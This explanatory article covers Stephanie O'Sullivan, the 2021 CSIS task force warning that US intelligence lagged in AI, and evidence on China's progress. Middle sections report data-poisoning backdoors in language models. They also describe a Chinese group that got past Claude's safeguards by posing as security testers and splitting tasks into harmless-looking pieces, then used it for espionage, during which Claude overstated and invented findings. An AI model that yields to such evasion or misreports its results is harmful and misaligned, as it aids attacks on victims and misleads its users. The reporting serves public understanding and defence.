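# Stephanie O'Sullivan on the risk of US intelligence falling behind China in AI

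## O'Sullivan's career and the CSIS task force

Stephanie O'Sullivan, who held the second-highest post in US intelligence until 2017, co-chaired the Technology and Intelligence Task Force. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, convened this group of mostly former US officials. In January 2021 CSIS published the task force's final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, which warned that American intelligence agencies had fallen behind in adopting artificial intelligence (AI) and could lose their advantage to rivals, above all China.

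The complaint was about getting existing technology into daily use, not inventing it. The task force still considered the agencies the best in the world at what they do, but wrote that they had reached that standing without much AI and were entering 2021 "flatly behind the technology curve".

### From engineer to second-in-command

O'Sullivan earned a degree in civil engineering in Missouri in 1982 and entered intelligence more or less by accident. In *Not on My Watch*, a 2016 interview with the satellite-imagery trade magazine Trajectory, she recalled answering a vaguely worded advertisement for an ocean engineer because she was an engineer and lived on a boat. The employer turned out to work for the intelligence agencies. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees*, she worked at the contractor TRW from 1983 to 1989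 and at the Office of Naval Intelligence from 1989 to 1995, then joined the CIA as a systems engineer.

O'Sullivan kept receiving invitations to apply for management jobs, according to a CIA profile (2009). From December 2005 she headed the agency's Directorate of Science and Technology, which develops the technical tools that officers use to collect and analyse intelligence. In December 2009 she moved up to associate deputy director, roughly the agency's chief operating officer.

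President Obama nominated O'Sullivan as principal deputy director of national intelligence in January 2011, and she held the post from February 2011 to January 2017. The principal deputy ranks second to the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community. This community consists of the 18 US government organisations that gather and analyse intelligence, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). O'Sullivan compared the job to conducting an orchestra when she spoke to the columnist Suzanne Kelly for The Cipher Brief's *IC Says Goodbye to one of its Highest Ranking Women*.

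Few people had spent longer than O'Sullivan bringing new technology into American intelligence. Until 2017 she had helped run the agencies that the task force found slow in 2020, so some of its criticism applied to her own tenure.

She has worked as a consultant since then. HII's *Stephanie L. O'Sullivan*, a profile on a defence contractor's website, lists her as a director of HRL Laboratories, a research company, and a trustee of In-Q-Tel, a fund that invests in start-ups for the intelligence agencies. She joined the board of the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government on space systems, in June 2017 and became its chair in June 2021, according to Virginia Tech's *Stephanie O'Sullivan*. She has also worked as an independent contractor for the CIA, according to CSET's *Stephanie O'Sullivan*, a profile from the Georgetown University centre where she was on the adjunct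 faculty.

### How intelligence work proceeds, and where AI enters

Professionals usually describe intelligence work as a cycle of tasking, collection, processing, analysis and distribution. Suppose the White House wants to know whether a foreign navy is preparing to put to sea. In tasking, managers turn the question into assignments, such as photographing the harbour by satellite or following the fleet's radio traffic from a listening station. Collection means gathering the raw material from satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and open sources, which are public or commercially available, such as shipping data and social media. Processing makes this material usable, for instance by translating a recording. In analysis, analysts weigh the pieces against each other and judge what they mean. In distribution, their judgement goes to whoever asked for it. At the top level, it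 goes into the President's Daily Brief, which O'Sullivan usually began her day with when she was in office.

AI can be used at each of these steps. Software can point a satellite at a new target when another sensor picks something up, without waiting for a person to notice. (O'Sullivan was already promoting satellites that "tip and cue" each other in 2016, though she did not describe this as AI.) Computer vision, which recognises objects in images, can count ships across thousands of photographs. Natural language processing, which works on text and speech, can translate and sort more messages than any staff could read. At the last step, software can help present the findings in a form that a busy official will take in.

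A large part of the task force's case was that relevant data, secret and public, already far exceeded what analysts could process. The task force also criticized the intelligence cycle because agencies start their own collection by reflex, when the answer may already be in their files or in public sources. It wanted agencies to search those first, with AI tools, and to reserve spies and satellites for information they can't get any other way, such as a hostile government's intentions.

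But an error early in the chain carries through to the later steps. An AI system's behaviour can drift once it is in use, and an adversary can plant false information in its training data. Analysts cannot reconstruct how some systems reach their answers, so they cannot easily tell a good answer from a corrupted one. The task force acknowledged these dangers and asked for testing as well as speed.

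### The task force and its sponsors

CSIS (2020) announced the project on 5 March 2020, with O'Sullivan and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, as co-chairs. Twelve commissioners joined them, including John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA; Rick Ledgett, a former deputy head of the NSA; Robert Cardillo, a former head of the agency that handles satellite imagery; and Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence community's advanced research arm. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar, was the only commissioner CSIS introduced without mentioning a past government post. No commissioner came from a civil liberties organisation. Kathleen Hicks, who directed CSIS's work on international security, was senior adviser, and Brian Katz, a CSIS fellow, ran the research.

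CSIS saw that many scholars had written about how new technology would affect warfare, but few had written, at least in unclassified form, about how it would affect intelligence. The project was to last twelve months, with three phases covering collection, analysis and distribution. Katz published an introductory brief in April 2020, one on collection in July and one on analysis in October, all under his own name. Meanwhile the task force held dozens of interviews and briefings with people from the agencies, the Department of Defense, Congress, universities and technology firms. These conversations were a good source on what delays the American bureaucracy but a much weaker one on how fast Chinese intelligence is advancing, which matters because much of the warning's urgency comes from the comparison with China.

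The task force made more than 100 recommendations and addressed the most important ones to the incoming DNI, who turned out to be Haines. She had left the task force at the end of July 2020 and was already DNI-designate when the Intelligence Studies Project, commissioner Stephen Slick's institute at the University of Texas, reported on the launch in *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021). She took up the post under President Biden, as her host at a later event recalled in *Digital Authoritarianism*, a transcript published by ODNI. Hicks and Katz both left in January 2021, according to CSIS, and Hicks became deputy secretary of defense the next month. O'Sullivan had joined the Biden transition's volunteer team for the intelligence community in November 2020. One recommendation would have put the principal deputy DNI, O'Sullivan's old post, in charge of innovation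 across the agencies. The task force's close ties to the new administration help to explain why people took notice of its advice, though they have no bearing on whether the advice was right.

Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and Thomson Reuters Special Services sponsored the work. All four sell services, software or data to the government. More than a dozen technology firms also briefed the task force, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Palantir and the defence technology company Anduril. The task force broadly recommended that the agencies buy more technology and buy it sooner, and both the sponsors and the firms that gave briefings stand to earn more if the agencies do so.

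CSIS disclosed the sponsors and named many of the firms, and there is no sign that any of them dictated the report's conclusions. The task force's central finding, that the main obstacle is the agencies' culture and not the technology, does not read like a sales pitch, but it is convenient for vendors because it faults the buyer rather than the product. The report probably deserves more trust on how the agencies buy and resist technology, which the task force's members knew at first hand, than on whether the products were ready. O'Sullivan's positions call for similar care because, as a trustee of In-Q-Tel, she has a professional commitment to the idea that agencies should draw on private technology, though she held that idea well before she left government.

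### What O'Sullivan herself has said

It is hard to tell how much of the warning is O'Sullivan's. The report was published in the task force's name, Katz wrote the interim briefs, and O'Sullivan was the only chair left after Haines's departure. CSIS did not list her among the ten commissioners taking part in the launch event on 14 January 2021, but that says little about her role, since Ledgett and Zegart were not listed either. The March 2020 announcement quoted Hicks and the president of CSIS, John Hamre, but neither co-chair. O'Sullivan presumably agreed with the main lines of the report, since she stayed as chair to the end, but it would be guesswork to credit her with any particular sentence.

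Most of her own recorded statements on technology come from her years as principal deputy. In her written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Prehearing Questions for Stephanie O'Sullivan*, before her confirmation in 2011, she promised to ensure that the agencies' scientists had the resources to "adapt or adopt technology where it is available from outside". The task force wanted something close to this ten years later. Her list of threats began with terrorism and included only one sentence on China's rise, after North Korea and Iran.

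She was more guarded about private companies than the 2021 report might suggest. At her confirmation hearing (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Nomination of Stephanie O'Sullivan to Be Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence*, 2011), Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that the agencies relied too heavily on contractors, who cost roughly 70 per cent more per position and kept the government from building its own expertise. O'Sullivan replied that contractors bring valuable skills and are useful for a "surge" in demand, but that the agencies should review contracts regularly so that they do not continue out of inertia.

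As budgets tightened during her time in office, O'Sullivan said at an industry event that protecting research meant "investing as well, not just holding pat and stagnating", according to Defense Daily's *ODNI To Protect R&D, Cyber, Workforce*.

By October 2015 China had moved up her list. In *Innovation and Diversity in the Cyber Fight*, a speech at a conference on cyber education in Georgia, O'Sullivan (2015) placed China and Russia among the more sophisticated attackers on the internet. She said the Chinese in particular "are cleaning us out" because Americans knew the simple precautions against deceptive emails and did not take them. She also asked managers to let their people take "smart" risks and to give them "top cover" when they fail. The task force used the same phrase about intelligence leaders in 2021, and made risk aversion one of its main criticisms of the agencies. The idea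 is the same in both, though the shared wording may be a coincidence because "top cover" is a common expression in government.

O'Sullivan came closest to the later warning in a March 2016 interview with *Trajectory*. She named big data analytics, the search for patterns in very large collections of data, among the greatest challenges facing the intelligence community, "both as a threat and an opportunity". The techniques that help American analysts could also help a foreign service see through an American officer's cover. She said that an agency that stands still becomes obsolete and irrelevant. In her view, universities should produce ideas, industry should turn them into usable capabilities, and government should put those capabilities to use. But she told The Cipher Brief that coordination, the ability to know what all the agencies can do and to use it together, would give the United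 States an advantage over the next decade or so.

None of these statements concerns AI, but they show that O'Sullivan had long shared the task force's general outlook on outside technology, risk and standing still. Her successor, Sue Gordon, did warn explicitly about AI before the task force met. Corrigan reported in 2019 that Gordon worried the United States would lose its edge unless its security agencies used tools such as machine learning to work faster. O'Sullivan is therefore linked to the claim about AI and China only as a chair of the task force that made it.

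There are roughly three views on what to do about the warning. The task force wants the agencies to adopt AI faster so that they stay ahead of China and other rivals. More cautious people think the agencies should adopt it only as fast as they can test it, because an unreliable or sabotaged system could leave them worse informed than before. Others would stop treating AI as a race at all, because they think racing makes every side less safe.

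## Whether China could take the lead in intelligence

The task force predicted that if the agencies failed to adapt, rival services, above all China's, would outdo them and American policymakers would start getting their intelligence elsewhere. It did not claim that either had happened yet. In its CSIS report, the task force still called the agencies the "global gold standard" despite their slowness with AI, but it expected their older methods to fail as rivals adopted the technology.

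### How China would gain the upper hand

The argument begins with civil-military fusion, China's policy of directing civilian technology to military and security uses. An American agency that wants commercial image-recognition software has to find a willing supplier and then buy the product, which can take years. The Chinese state can steer what companies develop and pass it on to its intelligence services, so the task force expected China to put commercial AI into intelligence work sooner and on a larger scale than the United States would. The task force saw the same ability in Russia but was mainly concerned about China.

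China could use these tools at home to keep American spies out. Biometric systems, which recognise people by physical features such as the face, can be combined with networked cameras to pick an officer out of a crowd and trace whom he met. The task force expected more "denied areas", places where human spying is hardly possible, and thought officers would have to change or abandon methods that had worked for decades. Better encryption could also block remote access to computers. This defensive use is probably the strongest part of the case, because Chinese cameras could identify a CIA officer even if the United States had better AI.

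The task force also expected AI to help China launch faster cyberattacks on the systems that American agencies use to collect information and communicate. It feared that intruders would then insert false examples into the data the agencies use to train their AI. In *The Intelligence Edge*, a CSIS brief from April 2020, Katz gave the example of an image classifier that mistakes a friend for a foe. He wrote there that AI-accelerated cyberattacks "could target" American systems, which was a little more careful than the "will target" in the task force's final report nine months later.

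Later research has made the worry about poisoned data more credible. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Yusuf Mahmood's 2026 testimony to a House committee for the America First Policy Institute, describes an experiment from October 2025. As few as 250 malicious documents planted a hidden trigger in models with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and larger models did not need more documents than smaller ones. Mahmood concluded that Chinese operatives could compromise the best American models this way. He was extrapolating, since current flagship models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. In his other example, the affected model was Chinese. DeepSeek unknowingly trained a backdoor into its R1 model from text that a lone Western researcher had planted in public code repositories.

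The task force concluded that "the upper hand will go to those who innovate and adapt fastest". The danger of data poisoning is in tension with that conclusion, because an agency that rushes a system into use without checking its training data is easier to attack.

### How the agencies could become irrelevant

Private competitors could overtake the agencies even if China never did. Companies now sell the kind of satellite images and signals data that only governments used to have, and anyone can read social media. The task force argued that any organisation with enough staff and money could use AI tools to sort this material and produce analysis about as good as the agencies', faster and at a fraction of the cost. An official who asks about a sudden mass protest, a disease outbreak or troop movements may need an answer within hours. If analysts wait for a secret source to report, the official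 will already have decided. Katz had called this challenge "existential" in 2020.

There is some evidence that private researchers have begun to overtake the US intelligence agencies on some subjects. *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project to the incoming Trump administration, lists subjects on which they are ahead: chip production in China, Russia's evasion of financial sanctions and terrorists' use of bitcoin. Secret sources often have little to offer on such economic and technical questions. The think tank conceded that nothing can replace the agencies' assessments where they have plenty of exclusive reporting. The agencies could therefore lose much of their work and still be indispensable for the rest.

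It is also unclear whether the country would be worse off. If a private American firm tells the president sooner that an epidemic has begun, the president is better informed and only the agencies lose. A bigger problem is that companies can sell the same information to everyone, and other countries have such companies too. Chinese firms were marketing intelligence on American forces during the 2026 war with Iran, according to a Washington Post article that Mahmood cites.

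### Frontier models

Whether China is catching up depends on what people mean by "behind". A country can have weaker models than its rival and still use AI more widely in government, and its intelligence services may use it better or worse than the rest of the government does.

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them. The research group Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Mahmood gave Congress the same average in April.

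The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a similar result that month when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, although DeepSeek's own figures imply a lag of only two months. Other estimates make the gap look even smaller. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October.

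When strong models all score above 90 per cent on a test, several months of progress may raise a score by only a few points. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 per cent on a public mathematics competition and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent, but on a software task that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. The estimates in months are probably a better guide than percentages, at least where they draw on hard tests that developers have not seen in advance.

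The gap has fluctuated. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind closed ones since January. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might be as much as nine months, with American export controls on chips and a crackdown on copying among the causes.

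Chinese companies have copied American models through distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The American AI company Anthropic counted over 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood thinks distillation explains why the lag is so regular. If he is right, Chinese companies can follow closely but not overtake. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, who testified to the same committee on the same day, disagreed in part. He said that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories publish innovations of their own.

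China is short of computing power. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Daniel Remler (2026) cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity if it exported no advanced chips. China looks unlikely to take the lead in frontier models in the near future.

### Use across government and the economy

Beijing may be less concerned about the lag than American officials suppose. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most kinds of mental work, though some Chinese companies are. The policymakers want AI used in factories, hospitals, schools and government services, which the state's "AI Plus" programme promotes. The German broadcaster DW described Chinese companies as building on "good enough" technology because American controls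 keep them from getting the best chips. If this is the plan, China could stay behind in models and still gain the lead in adoption that worried the task force.

The plan's success is harder to judge. Chan's best figures are for open-weight models. Chinese ones have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy. But downloads by programmers in Japan or California don't measure how Chinese ministries use AI, and Chan also credits American companies with spreading AI through their own economy. There seems to be no published measure of how much the two governments use it. The task force's fear on this point is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has come true.

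### Use in intelligence work

The warning was ultimately about how intelligence services use AI, and the public evidence is weakest on that question. The Special Competitive Studies Project wrote in a January 2025 memo that American services were "losing ground to counterparts in China, Israel, and elsewhere", but it gave no source. The memo is also not much of a second opinion, because its opening passages closely match the 2021 report, including the words "Driven by artificial intelligence (AI) and associated emerging technologies".

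Chinese military procurement records are more informative. Researchers at CSET, the Georgetown centre whose founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on the task force, analysed these records for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). According to Remler's summary, the PLA is adopting more advanced AI systems, particularly from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and at least some units have begun using them for intelligence tasks. Remler also describes leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with military and intelligence clients. GoLaxy used a system based on DeepSeek's technology to build psychological profiles and run fake personas in influence campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

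Remler reads the procurement data as a sign of experimentation. He judges the Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning but too immature for wider use. He also notes that the American military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude to help with targeting in Iran in 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure is evidence of speed but not of whether the targets were right, and it concerns the military more than the civilian agencies. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States invents AI but, unlike China, doesn't put it to use.

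### A Chinese operation with an American model

In the best-documented case of a Chinese group spying with AI, the group used an American model, Anthropic's Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but does not explain how the company identified the group. The operators used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

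The operators evaded Claude's safeguards by posing as security firm employees doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A person chose each target. Claude then searched the network for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tried out stolen passwords. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents by intelligence value, and the operator took five to 20 minutes to review the result. Claude therefore did some of the processing and analysis as well as the collection.

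Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it cannot tell how common such operations are overall.

The group used an American frontier model, so it did not need China to lead in models, or even a Chinese model. Most of its hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, and it built the system that connected them to Claude. This supports the task force's view that putting technology to use can matter more than inventing it. It does not support the idea that China is fast because of civil-military fusion, since the key technology came from a foreign company. A foreign company can also cut off access. Once Anthropic noticed the operation, it banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

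A service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids that risk because, as Remler points out, no American company can watch it or cut it off. Such models are getting better at this work. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, attack a simulated company network in a 32-step task. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to attack. Remler argues that American policymakers should ask what Chinese systems can do and worry less about how far they trail. That seems right for cyber espionage, since the victim of an attack gains nothing from a better model existing elsewhere.

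### How well civil-military fusion works

The task force described Beijing's intentions more than its achievements. The task force wrote in its report that China "is betting" that its strategy will speed up the deployment of new technology, and in the next sentence that this "will provide" Beijing with a distinct advantage.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 backs the policy by obliging all organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and Remler writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the party. But he says "practical friction" slows adoption. The PLA has to connect AI to old software and data systems, and its commanders have to decide when to trust a machine and who answers for its mistakes. American agencies have similar problems.

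The procurement data fit more than one account of military-civil fusion. Of the organisations that won AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, 70 per cent were nontraditional vendors that reported no state ownership. Civilian companies evidently supply the military, as the task force expected, but they do it by winning contracts, much as American companies do. Counting vendors also doesn't establish whether the products worked or how soon anyone used them.

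The task force compared China's plans with what the United States actually does, so its comparison probably makes the Chinese system look more efficient than it is. Some members had presumably seen secret intelligence on China's actual progress, but they could not have cited it.

### What outsiders can know

Secret services hide their successes, so the public evidence on China comes largely from operations that someone caught or leaked. Procurement notices leave out whatever the services buy in secret or build themselves. Remler accepts that unclassified sources cannot fully show how ready Chinese AI is for military use, and the House Homeland Security Committee put part of its November 2026 report on Chinese models into a classified annex. American agencies also keep much of their use of AI secret. China's services could be far more capable than the public evidence shows, or they could be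 struggling with the same problems as the CIA.

The US government may not know much more. The task force found that American agencies had given foreign science and technology a lower priority than subjects such as leadership and military affairs. It wanted them to double the number of posts for collecting intelligence on it by 2023, and to set up a unit to assess rivals' emerging technologies. Four years later the Special Competitive Studies Project was still asking the DNI to organise regular comparisons of American and foreign capabilities. Both groups were sure that China was gaining, even though they were asking the government to start the work that would show whether it was.

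## Whether the agencies should adopt AI faster and rely on private companies

American agencies can adopt AI faster, though they cannot control how quickly China's services do. The task force found plenty of usable tools and enough companies willing to sell them. It thought a culture of distrusting change and punishing failure held the agencies back more than technology did.

### Why the agencies are slow

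According to the CSIS report, intelligence leaders often stay in a post for only two or three years, and an AI project can take longer than that to produce results. A leader who starts one has to find the money and take the blame if it fails, while a successor may get the credit. Analysts who trust their established methods tend to drop a tool that doesn't obviously help them. Data scientists often work apart from the people who collect and analyse intelligence, and have no clear route to senior posts. The officials who approve purchases may know little about software, so the task force wanted the agencies to train them even before training the analysts.

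With incentives like these, officials weigh the risk of acting and overlook the risk of doing nothing. Suppose an agency is considering software that sorts intercepted messages. If it buys the software and a foreign service tampers with it, there will be an inquiry, and investigators can blame whoever signed the contract. If it doesn't buy the software, some messages will go unread, and probably nobody will ever learn which of them mattered. The task force wanted officials to weigh both risks. It cited the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs spies abroad, as an example of people who watch security closely and still attempt bold operations.

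But "culture" is a broad term, and the task force described obstacles that a bolder attitude would not remove. Agencies label their data differently and keep it in systems that cannot exchange it. Companies can pay casual workers to label training data, but secret material must be labeled by people with security clearances, who do most of it by hand. The task force also conceded that a small gain may not justify the time an analyst spends learning a new tool. Rejecting a poor tool is sensible, but it is hard for outsiders to distinguish from resistance to change.

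### What the delay could cost

The task force provides little data on procurement times. One software firm reported a ten-month wait between winning a contract award and being under contract. Another reported 2.5 years from the agency's requirements to the first delivery. Each figure comes from a single unnamed firm, so neither is an average for the agencies.

Such delays could let a Chinese intelligence service put AI into use before an American agency does, even though China's industry is weaker. Suppose a Chinese company matches an American model seven months after its release, which is the average lag that Epoch AI estimated, and the American agency needs 30 months from that release to put the American model into use. The Chinese service would be first if it fielded the Chinese model in less than 23 months. If the American agency took ten months, the Chinese service would have only three.

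The example also understates the problem if the agency committed to a model at month 0, because the model would be two and a half years old when installed. By then, Chinese companies would have matched whatever American companies released at month 23, so the best Chinese models would be almost two years ahead of the agency's.

These numbers are only an illustration, since they combine an anecdote from 2020 with an estimate from 2026. The firm's 2.5 years ran from a set of requirements to a first delivery. An agency might write its requirements before or after a particular model appears, and a first delivery is not the same as daily use. Nobody outside China knows how long its intelligence services take to adopt a model. Their lag behind American models also disappears if they use one, as the hackers who used Claude did in 2025. Still, whatever the exact figures, a lead of a few months in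 industry does little for an agency that takes years to buy the technology.

### The task force's remedies

The task force wanted the DNI to make innovation the principal deputy's responsibility and top priority. One senior official would then answer for it across all 18 organisations. The deputy and the agency heads would draw up a framework for weighing the risk that a purchase fails against what the agencies would lose by not making it. The task force did not explain how to measure that loss. Any figure would be partly a guess, and a vendor or an enthusiastic manager could easily inflate it, but having to write one down would at least make officials consider the question.

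It also recommended that agencies give users early prototypes, collect their comments and improve the software as they go, instead of waiting for a finished product as they now tend to do. Each agency would choose one major system as a "pathfinder" for AI and open it to software from any vendor.

The task force made several proposals to bring officials and technologists together. An Intelligence Innovation Board under the DNI's office would meet every quarter, with members from technology companies, investors, researchers and the agencies. Eight to ten intelligence officers would spend a year at a technology organisation, and a similar number of outside technologists would work in the agencies. To attract the outsiders, the task force would have replaced the usual lifelong duty to submit one's writing for government review with one that covered only topics related to their work and lasted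 a limited number of years. The exchanges are tiny for a community of this size, so they could spread knowledge but would hardly fill a shortage of engineers.

Finally, the task force asked for a technology fund that agencies could spend over several years. The money would go toward developing technology that companies have little reason to build, such as AI for sensitive intelligence collection, and toward investments in biotechnology and quantum computing.

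For most other technology, the agencies would be a "fast follower" of industry, tracking the new products that companies invent and adopting them soon after release. The task force reasoned that the best AI now comes from companies that sell to the whole world. An agency that built its own would have to cover the whole cost itself, while a company can spread it over millions of customers. But rival intelligence services can follow the same companies or their foreign competitors, so this strategy gives the United States an advantage only if its agencies follow faster or combine the products with secret information that only they have.

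Although the task force found no shortage of willing suppliers, it also warned that the agencies could no longer assume that America's leading technology firms would support them. Both can be true, because even many willing start-ups are a poor substitute for the company with the best model.

### What the agencies have done since

In October 2021 the CIA announced a new post of chief technology officer and a fellowship to bring in outside technologists for a year or two. Its larger changes to buying came in February 2026, when the CIA (2026) announced an acquisition framework with central vetting of vendors, quicker approval for software to run on its systems and a way to adopt prototypes. The agency said it aimed to shorten the time between defining a need and having permission to use the product, which is close to the delay the second firm had complained about. Bloomberg's *CIA Looks to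 Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) described the framework as an effort to compete better with China.

Director John Ratcliffe gave some early results on 30 June at a conference held by Amazon's cloud computing business. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, he said that the CIA had made nearly 400 purchases under the framework, a number that would once have taken several years, and that it aimed to complete most commercial purchases within six months. It had opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, and was standardising its data. Ratcliffe said the CIA would "take smart risks" and correct course along the way, as O'Sullivan had asked managers to do in 2015.

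If the CIA can get a frontier model into use within six months, it would be using the model in the example above a month before the Chinese equivalent existed. But buying a model is only part of getting it into use, and a count of purchases does not show how many involved AI or whether officers use what the agency bought. Ratcliffe credited technology with helping the CIA find an American pilot shot down over Iran, but he did not say what AI contributed, if anything.

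The NSA has mostly discussed plans. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September that the agency's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. Public evidence of the reforms meant to cover the whole intelligence community, such as the innovation board and the fund, is much harder to find.

The DNI now has a role in AI that the task force did not propose. On 4 October 2026, President Trump chose DNI Jay Clayton to lead a new federal task force on AI, which Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI*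 (Gold, 2026) reported that the new task force focuses on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

The 2021 proposal called for the DNI's deputy to push the agencies to use AI, while Clayton's new job is largely to deal with the companies that make it. His role may give the agencies earlier warning of new developments in AI. But he also heads agencies that buy from the companies he is leading the effort to police, which may make it harder for a company to refuse an intelligence agency.

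### The risks of depending on companies

A company that supplies AI to the agencies can limit how they use it. The task force accepted that some firms would not want to work with the agencies, and hoped that openness about ethical rules would reassure others. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in early 2026 after a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. There is a good argument that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide which lawful operations the country carries out. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and an agency that dislikes the terms can look for another supplier.

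Switching to another company is harder once an agency has built its work around one. At the conference where Ratcliffe spoke, Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving their work onto its cloud. According to FedScoop, the company said the programme would "eliminate the migration costs" that had kept some work on the agencies' own systems. The credits reduce the cost of moving to Amazon's cloud, but not the cost of leaving it. The task force recommended negotiating rights to the data and requiring standard connections, so that an agency can replace one vendor's AI with another's. This is good advice, but an agency has to insist on these terms before it signs, when it is also under pressure to sign quickly.

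Conflicts of interest are another problem. Companies with seats on an innovation board would help define needs that they could then offer to meet, and an officer on exchange may be hoping for a job at the host company. The task force, which had vendors as sponsors, thought some risk was unavoidable if inventors were to understand what users need. It described the board as a place for discussion and gave it no power to buy anything. That is a fair reply, but the task force recommended the board without any rules on members' financial interests, which would have been easy to add.

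### The order against Anthropic

The task force said less about the danger that the government itself might interrupt the supply. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic publicly launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to that model and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

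The government did not publish the order or its reasons at the time. Anthropic said the government was concerned about reported ways of getting around the models' safety controls, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other models. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling chip companies they need a licence for particular customers. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this order unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation on foreign military intelligence.

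Supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, the day of Ratcliffe's speech, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, which is short compared with a procurement that takes years. It is not public whether any intelligence agency was using the two models. But the episode exposed a weakness in the fast-follower strategy, because an agency cannot follow a company's lead if another part of the government has stopped that company. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no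 such review was needed, according to S&P Global (2026). The intelligence agencies therefore had no formal chance to object.

Having several suppliers protects an agency if one company fails or refuses to cooperate. It helps less when the government restricts the newest models of two leading companies within weeks. Installing a model on the agency's own computers would make a sudden cut-off less likely, but the model would still become outdated if updates stopped.

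The order would also have disrupted the task force's plans to work with allies. The CSIS report called for the United States to develop AI on a shared cloud with its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British analysts, as foreign nationals, could not have worked with the two models while the order was in force.

In the government's defence, a follower gains no advantage over rivals that can use the same model on the same day, and officials may have had secret reasons to fear that. The task force wrote in 2021 that export controls were ill-suited to preserving an advantage in AI, because the technology is widely available from the start. That was too sweeping, since controls on chips do seem to have held Chinese companies back. Its doubts look better founded for controls on access to models, at least when the order also cuts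 off Americans.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 the same tension arose in the NSA's speciality, making and breaking codes. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when they discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that internet security relies on. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

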